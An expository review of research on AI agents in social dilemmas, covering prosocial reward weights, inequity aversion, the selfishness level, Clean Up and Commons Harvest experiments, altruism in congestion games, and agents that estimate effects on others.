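# AI agents that take account of others in conflict: how they are designed and whether they cooperate

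## Why agents that count only their own reward end up in conflict

Research on cooperative and ethical AI agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of an objective) studies how an agent should act when its interests partly conflict with those of other programs or people. Most of these situations are *social dilemmas*, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. Fishing fleets that share one stock face such a dilemma, as do countries that would each rather leave emission cuts to the rest. AI agents face them wherever they trade, bid, make bookings or share a road, and an agent that counts only its own reward has no reason to restrain itself.

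Agents that count only their own reward can produce bad outcomes together even when none of them malfunctions. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the Dow Jones index lost about 9% in a very short time, and automated traders reacting to the market and to each other played a major part. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses the crash as its example of a disastrous interaction between algorithms. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined Friday evening on which three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and prices surge. Hundreds of people go without dinner while restaurants that are fully booked on paper have empty tables, even though every system performed flawlessly by its own objective.

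### Three small games

The prisoner's dilemma reduces the problem to two agents who each make one choice. They choose at the same time, and neither can hold the other to a promise. In each cell below, the first number is agent A's reward and the second is agent B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose B cooperates. Then A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Suppose B defects. Then A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection pays more either way, so an agent that wants only its own payoff need not even guess what the other will do. (Many papers, Conitzer and Oesterheld's among them, give the lone defector 4 instead of 5. The argument is the same.)

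A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, since an agent that switches to cooperation lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one agent defects, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. The two agents receive a total of 2 at the equilibrium, compared with 6 if both cooperate.

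The loss arises because a selfish objective counts what an agent gains by defecting but not how much this reduces the other agent's reward. In the table, an agent that switches to defection against a cooperator gains 2 and reduces the other agent's reward by 3. Against an agent that already defects, it gains 1 and reduces the other's reward by 4.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two motives for defection, greed and fear. Greed applies when exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it, and fear applies when mutual defection gives a higher payoff than being exploited. The prisoner's dilemma involves both motives, while the stag hunt involves only fear. In one version of the stag hunt, two hunters who work together get 4 each. If only one deserts, the deserter gets 3 and the other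 gets 0. If both desert, each gets 1. Neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who cooperates, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is mutual desertion. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate.

In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets 0. The only motive for defecting (holding course) is greed, the hope of getting 4 instead of 3, since swerving alone (1) still beats crashing (0). The equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one driver yields. Each driver prefers the one in which the other yields, so each has a reason to look as if it will never swerve.

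Conflict here means an outcome that every party likes less than some other outcome they could have reached together. Mutual defection, the abandoned hunt and the crash in these games all qualify. Even a fiercely fought game of chess is not a conflict in this sense, because the winner prefers the result to any other.

Agents that count only their own reward can end up in conflict even when they want nearly the same thing. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two agents jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for having picked the lower level, or 2 if they tie. At 7 and 7, both get 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, which gives the other a reason to drop to 5, and the undercutting stops only at 0 and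 0, where each gets 2. Adding more quality levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the shared interest, but the only equilibrium is still for both to pick 0.

### Learning from reward

Most of the agents in this research learn their behaviour through *reinforcement learning* rather than by calculating equilibria. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it the most reward. As Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) explain in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, the reward indicates only how satisfactory an action was, so the agent has to try each action many times to discover the best one.

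Training produces a *policy*, the rule by which the agent picks its action in each situation. Many learning methods also estimate a *value function*, the total future reward the agent can expect from a given situation, so the agent can favour a move that brings no reward now but leads to reward later. Later rewards count for less. In the standard formulation, described in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022), the agent maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a typical setting, an apple a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now.

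Each agent learns to maximise the sum of its own rewards, which leaves out the rewards of other agents. When several such learners train together, each treats the others as part of the environment, even though they react to what it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner tries both moves and finds that defection brings more reward whatever its partner is currently doing. It gradually defects more often, and so does its partner. Baumann's simulated learners, left to themselves, learned to defect.

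### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

A choice between two buttons is too simple to model sharing a river or an orchard well. Leibo and colleagues therefore introduced the *sequential social dilemma*, a social dilemma that plays out over many steps in a simulated world, where cooperating takes a series of actions rather than a single move. In one of their first games, two agents gathered apples and could use a beam to knock each other out of play for a while. Agents trained where apples were scarce fired the beam often, and much more than agents trained where apples were plentiful.

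Two later games became the standard tests. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) put five agents on a grid, where each sees only its surroundings and earns 1 point per apple. Agents can also fine one another. The agent that fires loses 1 point, and the one it hits loses 50.

*Clean Up* is a public goods problem, in which somebody has to do work that benefits everybody. Agents eat apples that grow in a field, but waste builds up in a river some distance away. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, and beyond a certain level none grow at all. Each episode begins just past that level, so no apples appear until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward and takes the agent away from the field. Each agent is therefore tempted to wait in the field for others to clean, but if they all wait, none of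 them eats.

*Commons Harvest* gives agents an incentive to take too many apples. Apples regrow only where other apples remain nearby. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, the chance of regrowth at each step is 5% with three or more apples within two squares, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. Once an agent eats the last apple in a patch, no more apples grow there for the rest of the episode. An agent that spares the last apple gives up a guaranteed point, and another agent may eat the apple a moment later.

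To check that these games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues restricted what some agents could do. In Clean Up, they removed some agents' ability to clean, which forced them to free-ride. In Commons Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking in sparse areas, which forced restraint. They then plotted what a cooperator and a defector each earned against the number of other cooperators. In both games, a group of cooperators did better than a group of defectors, but an individual still had a reason to defect.

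*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed account of how selfish learners fail, using an earlier version of the harvest game. A single agent, alone on a small map, learned to harvest sustainably, so the algorithm was capable of learning the task. Agents in groups at first wandered more or less at random and collected plenty of apples. By about episode 900 each had become more skilled at collecting them and headed straight for the dense patches, and the harvest collapsed. At the low point, the agents gathered less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random, and the map was bare about halfway through each episode.

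In this version, the beam removes its target from play for 25 steps. From around episode 1,500, the agents learned that shooting a rival leaves more apples for the shooter. As the shooting spread, fewer agents were harvesting at any moment, so the trees survived and the total climbed back to slightly above its starting level. This solved the group's resource problem, though few designers would choose the method. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents' behaviour was much less sustainable.

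Hughes and colleagues found that their self-interested baseline failed in both games, and better learning algorithms have not changed this. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), agents trained with plain PPO, a widely used current method, rarely cleaned the river. In Commons Harvest, they collected half as much as agents of one design that also gave weight to how others were doing. Language models fare little better. In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which used variants of the two games, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, and every team eventually exhausted the orchard.

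### Where the research came from

The idea of building agents that act well towards others comes from two fields that for a long time had little to do with each other. Machine ethics, which took up the moral question first, tries to give machines ethical principles or a procedure for finding them. It typically studies the decisions of a single agent. In the Moral Machine project at MIT, for example, about three million people judged whom a malfunctioning self-driving car should spare, in scenarios where no other car was trying to exploit its principles.

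Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the technical work and noted that the previous such survey, from 2006, had covered only decisions by single agents. They distinguished individual frameworks, in which an agent judges the ethics of its own and others' actions, from collective frameworks, in which several agents decide together on an ethical course, and listed eight works of the first kind and five of the second. The collective works mostly proposed social norms with penalties attached, or ways of combining moral judgements by vote. One modelled each Moral Machine participant's preferences and merged the models into a single electorate. This method is meant for people who disagree about what is right, and it does little to help when two agents both know what would be best for the pair but each gain by doing something else. Five years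 later, Chaput and colleagues noted that many works still considered an agent alone in its environment. They argued that even a perfectly ethical agent will have to deal with others that follow different principles, or none.

Multi-agent research has always included other players, but it has often left out ethics. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorted strategic situations by how far the parties' interests coincide: pure common interest, mixed motives, and pure conflict, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Machine learning had become famous through games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which the players have no reason to cooperate. Pure conflict also made up around 10–15% of the multi-agent work that machine-learning papers cited, compared with 2% in economics. Dafoe and colleagues urged the field to focus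 more on mixed motives, which are far more common in theory and, they believed, in life. They also took agents' basic preferences as given and left the task of shaping them to alignment research, which deals with the relation between a machine and the human it serves. This division left out the question of whether, and how much, an agent ought to care about its *counterpart*.

### Measures of success

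Reward measures a single learner's progress, but Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number is enough to measure the progress of a group with mixed motives, so researchers report several.

The *cooperation rate* is the share of choices that are cooperative. In Clean Up, no single move counts as cooperation, so researchers measure how much waste the agents remove. *Total welfare* is the sum of all payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 5 when one agent exploits the other. A possible weakness of this measure is that exploitation scores almost as high as cooperation.

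*Equality* corrects for that. The usual formula takes the differences between all pairs of agents' returns R and compares them with the total:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

With N agents, E is 1 when all earn the same and 1/N when one earns everything. If a defector earns 5 and its victim earns 0, E is 0.5.

*Survival of the shared resource* needs its own measure because a group can collect high rewards for a short time while depleting the resource. Perolat and colleagues use the average step at which agents collect their rewards; a low average means the agents used up the resource early.

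*Resistance to exploitation* is how well an agent limits its losses against partners that don't cooperate. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a partner that always defects, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 while its partner earns 50, and an agent that always defects earns 10. The interesting designs earn close to 10 against this partner but still cooperate with partners that cooperate in return. Hughes and colleagues conceded that some of their agents were "quite exploitable", because they sustained cooperation only when the whole population disliked earning more than others.

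A group's total reward can hide large inequalities between its members, as a Clean Up experiment by Mohamed and colleagues shows. They trained five agents that each counted the others' average outcome as well as their own. The group collected 1,530 apples, more than the groups of any other design tested, but its poorest agent got nothing. The richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Mohamed and colleagues therefore also report the lowest individual return and the *Nash welfare*, a geometric mean that equals the ordinary average when all agents earn the same and falls towards zero when any of them has nothing. This group averaged about 300 apples per agent, but its Nash welfare was 70. A group of agents designed to dislike unequal outcomes collected about 12% fewer apples, but each member did roughly a fifth of the cleaning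 and ate roughly a fifth of the apples, and the group's Nash welfare was 270.

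## Giving other agents' outcomes a weight in the objective

The most direct way to make an agent take account of others is to change what it maximises. The designer adds a term for the other agents' outcomes to the environment's reward, and the agent then learns as usual. Researchers call the added term an *intrinsic reward*. Most designs use one of three formulas. All three can make mutual cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but each leaves different problems unsolved.

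### Three formulas

The first formula adds a multiple of social welfare to the agent's own payoff:

Vᵢ = uᵢ + λW

Here uᵢ is the agent's own payoff, W is social welfare (the sum of all agents' payoffs) and λ is the *prosocial weight*. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish. Because W includes the agent's own payoff, that payoff gets a weight of 1 + λ and every other agent's gets a weight of λ, so the agent always gives its own payoff the most weight.

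In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, mutual cooperation gives A 3 and the pair 6, which is worth 3 + 6λ to A. Defecting against a cooperator gives A 5 and the pair 5, which is worth 5 + 5λ. If B cooperates, cooperating is therefore at least as good for A when λ is at least 2. If B defects, cooperating is worth 5λ to A and defecting is worth 1 + 2λ, so λ only needs to be at least 1/3. Cooperating is thus A's best reply to either move when λ is above 2, and at exactly 2 A is indifferent if B cooperates.

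If an agent gives total welfare a moderate weight, between 1/3 and 2, it cooperates with a defector and defects against a cooperator. Two such agents are in effect playing chicken, and in each equilibrium one exploits the other. Without the weight, exploitation would not be stable. The pair's total rises from 2 under mutual defection to 5, but the exploiter gets all 5.

The second formula comes from psychology, where *social value orientation* means a person's preference about how to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) distinguishes competitive people, who maximise the gap between their own and others' outcomes, from prosocial people, who maximise the joint outcome, and altruistic people, who maximise the benefit to others. A single angle φ covers all of these:

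Vᵢ = cos φ · uᵢ + sin φ · ū₋ᵢ

where ū₋ᵢ is the average payoff of the other agents. At 0° the agent is selfish, at 45° it weighs both sides equally, and at 90° it cares only about others. At −45° it values another agent's loss as much as its own gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator pays from about 34°. At that angle the other agent's payoff counts two-thirds as much as one's own, the same ratio as at λ = 2.

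Reinforcement learning researchers also use the angle as a target. The agent earns its ordinary reward but prefers outcomes in which the ratio of others' rewards to its own matches the angle. With a target of 45°, mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy this preference equally, since each gives the agents equal payoffs, and only the agent's ordinary reward favours cooperation.

The third formula, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, is *inequity aversion*. It penalises differences between agents:

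Vᵢ = uᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(uⱼ − uᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(uᵢ − uⱼ, 0)

The agent loses α for each point by which another agent is ahead of it, and β for each point by which it is ahead of another, averaged over the N − 1 others. Hughes and colleagues use "envy" and "guilt" as shorthand for these two penalties. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits a cooperator finishes 5 points ahead, so the outcome is worth 5 − 5β to it. Mutual cooperation is worth 3, so a guilt penalty of 0.4 per point is enough to sustain it. The guilt penalty gives neither agent a reason to leave mutual defection, because an agent that cooperates alone gets 0 and loses a further 5α to envy for finishing 5 points behind.

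The table gives the value of each outcome to agent A. The last column uses α = 1 and β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Own payoff | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 9 | 15 | 3 |
| Only A defects | 5 | 10 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Only A cooperates | 0 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Inequity aversion turns the game into a stag hunt, in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium. A large λ removes that equilibrium, but it also makes the agent keep cooperating with a partner that never cooperates.

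### How much weight is enough

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, gave the threshold a name and a general method. The *selfishness level* of a game is the smallest λ at which some outcome with the highest possible total is also a Nash equilibrium. To find it, take each deviation from that outcome that would benefit the deviator, and divide the deviator's gain by the loss in social welfare. The largest of these ratios is the level. (If several outcomes share the highest total, the one with the smallest such ratio counts, provided no agent gains by moving from it to another of them.)

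In the prisoner's dilemma, the defector gains 2 and the total falls by 1, so the level, which is the gain divided by the loss, is 2. If a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, as in many papers, the gain is 1, the loss is 2, and the level is 1/2. This one-point change cuts the required weight by three-quarters, so you can infer little about an agent from its λ without knowing which game it is playing. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the level.

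Papers also measure the weight on different scales. Apt and Schäfer show that several common formulas are equivalent after a conversion. For example, a λ of 2 corresponds to a weight of two-thirds on the total payoff and one-third on one's own. With two agents, this is the same as a weight of 0.4 on the other's payoff and 0.6 on one's own.

How group size affects the selfishness level depends on how the benefits of cooperation are distributed. Suppose each cooperator gives up c to provide a benefit b to every other agent. The selfishness level for n agents is c/(b(n−1) − c). With c = 1 and b = 2, the level falls from 1 for two agents to 1/19 for eleven, since each act of cooperation helps more agents. In a public goods game where a central authority doubles all contributions and divides them evenly, the level rises from 0.5 for four agents to 0.9 for twenty, because a contribution produces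 the same total benefit in any group but the contributor gets back a smaller share of it in a larger one.

For the tragedy of the commons the level is infinite, but a finite λ can still bring agents close to the best total. Suppose two agents each take a share of a resource, and each unit is worth 1 minus their combined share. The total is highest when they take half the resource between them. At that point, taking slightly more barely reduces the group's total but still benefits the taker, so no finite λ removes the temptation entirely. Selfish agents take two-thirds between them and get 89% of the best total. At λ = 2, they take 55% and get 99%.

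A more serious limitation is that the definition requires only that at least one equilibrium be optimal. In the Traveler's Dilemma of the previous section, an agent that drops from quality 7 to quality 6 gains 1 but lowers the pair's total by 2, so a λ of 1/2 keeps both at 7. But both picking 0 remains an equilibrium however large λ is. An agent that raises its quality alone does not improve the service and only shifts its half of the bonus to the other agent. The total stays the same, so a weight on the total gives neither agent a reason to raise its quality alone.

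### Guilt and envy in Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Hughes and colleagues had to adapt Fehr and Schmidt's formula because agents in a sequential game earn rewards at different moments. An agent eating an apple is ahead at that instant even if it spent the past minute cleaning. So they gave each agent a running total of everyone's rewards that counts older rewards less, and applied the penalties to differences between these totals at every step. This requires agents to see one another's rewards, which designers can rarely arrange outside a simulation.

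In Clean Up, when groups of five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them came to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the group's return was high. The envy penalty did not help in this game. In Commons Harvest, guilt improved results slightly and envy improved them much more, even when only one agent in five was envious.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what an agent can do to reduce each penalty. In Clean Up, an agent can reduce its guilt fastest by cleaning, which makes apples grow for the others. An envious agent can fine those who are ahead, but fines do not make cleaning more attractive. In Commons Harvest, cooperation means holding back, and an envious agent can fine an over-harvester just when it takes too much. Guilt is a noisier signal there, because whether an apple is safe to eat depends on how many other apples are nearby at that moment.

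Groups of envious agents that preserved the orchard lost a large part of its value to fines. Agents with guilt avoided these losses but were easy to exploit.

Part of the benefit may come from easier learning rather than better motives. A selfish learner has trouble connecting an apple it eats now with a bare orchard hundreds of steps later, whereas guilt and envy penalise over-harvesting almost at once. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. But the preferences also changed behaviour in simpler two-agent games. In one, guilty agents pressed a button that gave away their own uneaten apples. In another, envious agents destroyed a richer neighbour's apples despite gaining nothing.

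### One prosocial agent among selfish ones

A designer usually controls only one of the agents in an encounter. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) asked whether it is worth making that agent prosocial if its partner is a selfish learner. Their agent maximises a weighted average of its own and its partner's reward, with equal weights in the experiments.

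An agent will risk hunting only if it thinks its partner is likely enough to hunt too. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's basic game, two agents who hunt together get 2 each, and an agent that forages gets 1 whatever the other does. Suppose a lone hunter loses 1. A selfish agent then hunts only if it thinks its partner will hunt with a probability of at least 2/3. An agent that weights both agents' outcomes equally values an outcome in which only one of them hunts at 0 (the average of −1 and 1), so the required probability falls to 1/3. Because this agent hunts more readily, its partner learns that hunting yields more than foraging and begins to hunt too, which confirms the first agent's expectation. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either agent more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting.

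In simulations of this two-agent game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed success. The prosocial agent also earned more, because both agents in a stag hunt prefer the same equilibrium. This is not true in the prisoner's dilemma, where Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

With five agents, the result depended on how they were connected. In a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. In a network where everyone played with everyone else, a single agent had little influence. In the hardest game, each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5, bears a cost for that effort, and receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group. Even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiple was high, they coordinated poorly.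 As in the Traveler's Dilemma, an agent that increases its effort alone only adds to the costs.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of agents in games on small grids. In one game, picking a young plant gave 1 point to the picker, while waiting for it to mature gave 2 points to both agents. A single prosocial agent helped, because agents moving at random often came across mature plants and so learned that waiting earned more points. In another game, a stag chased whichever agent was closer, and both agents had to step on it at the same moment to gain 5 points each. One prosocial agent made little difference, because agents rarely caught the stag together by chance, and an agent that never succeeds cannot learn the value of success, however much weight it gives its partner's reward.

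### Mixed groups and combined preferences

In most early experiments every agent had the same preferences. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave the members of a group different social value orientations and trained them in two sequential games. Agents from mixed groups behaved in more varied ways and learned policies that performed well in a wider range of circumstances. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, report that mixed groups also collected more in total than uniform ones in Clean Up. This is probably because the game needs some agents to clean and others to eat, but a mixture with a high total may leave the most generous agents with most of the work.

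Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tried to get both a high total and a fair division from one formula:

V = (w · Rₛₑₗf^ρ + (1 − w) · Rₒₜₕₑᵣ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here each R is an agent's total future reward, and w is the weight the agent gives its own reward. At ρ = 1, the objective is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values of ρ reduce the value of unequal outcomes. With equal weights, a split of 3 and 3 is worth 3 at any ρ, while a split of 5 and 0 is worth 2.5 at ρ = 1 and 1.25 at ρ = 0.5.

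Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a harder version of Clean Up, in which half of all attempts to clean failed. They ran each design ten times:

| Design | Reward per step, both agents together | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |
| Each agent receives the average reward | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
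| Selfish | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |

When both agents maximised only the average of their two rewards, one did all the cleaning while the other ate nearly all the apples. Altruism increased cleaning, and the fairness term spread it between the two agents. In Commons Harvest the combined design again did best, with 0.72 per step against 0.58 for averaged rewards, though this comparison used a single random seed. The fairness term added little there because the agents' shares were already nearly equal.

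Wei and colleagues chose the weights by searching for settings that worked, so a designer facing a new game would have to search again. The best setting for w was 0.3, which means that each agent counted its partner's outcome more than twice as much as its own. Peysakhovich and Lerer had advised against going past equal weights, since an agent that values its partner's outcome more than its own may give up more than the partner gains. An agent can sustain such losses if its partner is equally selfless, but probably not if its partner is selfish.

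### Taking the weight from people

Because almost everyone sets the weight by trial and error, Mehta and Shah tried to measure it in people in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026). They used data on 40 participants who chose between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for both themselves and a partner, and regularly rated their happiness. They estimated a guilt weight of 1.118, which measures how much more a participant's happiness drops when the partner loses through the participant's choice than when the partner loses through their own.

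Mehta and Shah then trained pairs of agents on a similar lottery. If the deciding agent gambled, it received a penalty equal to the guilt weight times how far its partner's result fell below the lottery's average. With the measured weight, agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4%. They chose it 39.8% of the time with a weight of 1, 15.0% with 0.5 and 10.1% with no guilt penalty.

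The match is weak evidence because the measured weight has a standard error of 7.39, more than six times the estimate (p = 0.44), so the data are compatible with no guilt. Each setting also had only one training run, which makes the difference between weights of 1 and 1.118 hard to interpret.

The selfish agents had the highest total return, 22.7 against 18.4 for those with the measured weight. Some of the gap may be the guilt penalty itself, which the returns appear to include. But selfish agents should also do better in this task because the partner faces the same safe payment and the same odds as the decider. A choice that maximises the decider's average payoff therefore also maximises the partner's, and adding guilt to an agent that already makes that choice can only make it too cautious. A weight measured in people reproduces how people choose, which may not be what leaves everyone best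 off.

### When total and fairness diverge

Suppose two agents can have either 3 each or a split of 6 and 1. The unequal split has the higher total, 7 compared with 6. If the weight λ on the total is above 2, even the agent that would get 1 prefers the unequal split, because 1 + 7λ then exceeds 3 + 6λ. The equal split has the higher Nash welfare, 3 compared with about 2.4. Two inequity-averse agents may disagree. At β = 0.4, the agent that would get 6 still prefers the unequal split, while the other prefers the equal one.

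Aversion to inequality can also lead to absurd preferences. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with an envy weight of 5. If this weight is applied directly to payoffs, an agent that gets 4 while another gets 5 values the outcome at −1, so it would prefer that both get nothing. Few people would call that fair. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off agent would do better to penalise low outcomes than gaps between agents.

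The right measure depends on whom the agents act for. If one company owns five warehouse robots, the total is the sensible objective, because nobody is wronged when one robot does all the cleaning. If the five agents represent five different people, a person who gets nothing has no reason to accept the arrangement, even if the total is high.

Repeated encounters can ease the conflict, because agents can take turns. Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes, which made further gains worth less to an agent that had been ahead. In a game where some agents must lose reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave a room, the agents then shared the lever-pulling rather than always leaving it to the same ones. In their 2025 experiment, Hughes and colleagues found that human groups playing Clean Up also succeeded by taking turns, but only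 when players could identify one another. Neither inequity aversion nor social value orientation depends on recognising individuals, so neither can explain why anonymity made the human groups fail.

### Why altruism can make congestion worse

In some games, the worst stable outcome, or equilibrium, gets worse when agents care about the total cost to everyone. The best-known examples are *congestion games*, in which agents choose routes or machines that become slower as more agents use them. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2010 that, when costs rise linearly with use, this ratio can reach (5 + 4a)/(2 + a), where a is the weight, from 0 to 1, that each agent gives to the total cost rather than its own. The worst case is thus 2.5 for selfish agents and 3 for completely altruistic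 ones.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, give a small example of how this happens. Three fully altruistic agents send traffic over six links. On three slow links, each user pays 2 for every agent on the link, and on three fast links, each user pays 1 for every agent on the link. Each agent can take a direct route with one slow and one fast link, or a detour with two slow links and one fast one. If all go direct, no two agents share a link, and each pays 3, for a total of 9. If all take the detour, two agents share every slow link, and each pays 9, for a total of 27.

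Selfish agents would not stay on the detours. One that switched alone would lower its own cost from 9 to 8, and the others would then gain by following. But the first switch also adds 1 to the other agents' combined cost, so the total stays at 27. An agent that cares only about the total therefore has no reason to switch, and three such agents can remain on the detours at three times the necessary cost.

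Sharing the cost of a facility can produce an even larger loss. Suppose ten agents share a facility that costs 20, although one that costs 1 would serve them equally well. A selfish agent would leave, paying 1 instead of 2. But the group must pay for both facilities until everyone has left, so the first departure raises the total from 20 to 21. If agents weigh the total and their own cost equally, this increase exactly offsets the saving, and they can all stay. For selfish agents, the worst case is a facility that costs 10.

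Altruism does improve the *best* equilibrium in both kinds of game, so it helps if something guides the agents to that equilibrium. It also helps in simpler congestion games where every agent chooses a single link from the same set. If no agent randomises in these games, the worst-case equilibrium cost falls from 4/3 of the lowest possible cost to exactly that cost as altruism increases.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) apply the λ formula to language-model agents in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. They point out that these congestion games are not social dilemmas, because no route is cooperative in itself and the best choice depends on where the others are. In a social dilemma as they define it, an agent that switches to cooperation raises the total payoff whatever the others do. The prisoner's dilemma fits this definition. Its total rises from 2 to 5 when one agent cooperates and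 to 6 when both do, so a large enough λ always makes cooperation the best choice. The detours, the shared facility, the Traveler's Dilemma and the project limited by its least diligent member do not fit. In those games the agents have to change their choices together, and a weight on the total gives none of them a reason to change first.

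## Estimating what a decision does to others

Most of the agents in the previous section could read one another's rewards, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. Car manufacturers, for example, have no reason to make their cars report their objectives to other manufacturers' cars. An agent that gives weight to others' outcomes must therefore estimate those outcomes. It can base its estimates on what its designer knows about the others, its own experience, or what it sees them do.

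### Leaving the key for the next agent

An early approach came from research on *side effects*, the harm an agent causes because its objective does not mention the thing it damages. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) rewarded an agent for leaving its surroundings so that it could still carry out other tasks. An agent that breaks a vase loses part of this reward because it can no longer do tasks that involve the vase. But the reward covers only what the agent itself could do. If a person in the room is eating, tasks that involve the food will soon become impossible, so the agent gains reward by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues removed this incentive by ignoring tasks that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing.

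Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, counted what *others* would be able to achieve. In their basic setting, one agent acts until it finishes its task, and others then act in the world as it left it. The first agent does not know exactly who they are or what they want. It has a set of possible value functions, each with a probability, and uses them to work out a bonus for its last step:

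reward for the last step = α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward, s′ is the state it leaves the world in, V(s′) is the future reward someone else could expect from that state, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right value function. On earlier steps the agent receives only α₁ · r₁. The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to others' expected future reward, respectively. The agent is selfish when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and it ignores its own reward when α₁ = 0. The value functions may belong to many agents or to one agent whose aims are uncertain, so the designer doesn't have to know how many others there are.

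Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also proposed several replacements for the expected value in this formula. To see how they differ, suppose an agent can leave a shared key in one of three places, and users A, B and C are equally likely to need it next. The first three columns of numbers give the reward each user could expect. The last three give each place's score under three rules.

| Where the agent leaves the key | A | B | C | Expected value | Worst case | No credit for improvement |
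|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it found it | −6 | −6 | −12 | −8 | −12 | −8 |
| Next to A and B | −2 | −2 | −18 | −7.3 | −18 | −10 |
| Midway between all three | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −10 |

The expected-value rule favours the place next to A and B, although this makes things much harder for C. The worst-case rule counts only the lowest value in the set, so it favours the midpoint. The last rule counts each user's value only up to its starting level, min(V(s′), V(s₀)). Under this rule, the agent loses reward for making someone worse off but gains nothing for making anyone better off, so it leaves the key where it was. In a small simulation where agents shared a doll, the three rules produced the same three behaviours.

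Another rule protects the worst-off agent by calculating each agent's expected value separately and counting only the lowest. When the deciding agent is unsure what a particular person wants, this rule averages over the possibilities for that person before comparing agents, whereas the worst-case rule uses the least favourable possibility, however unlikely.

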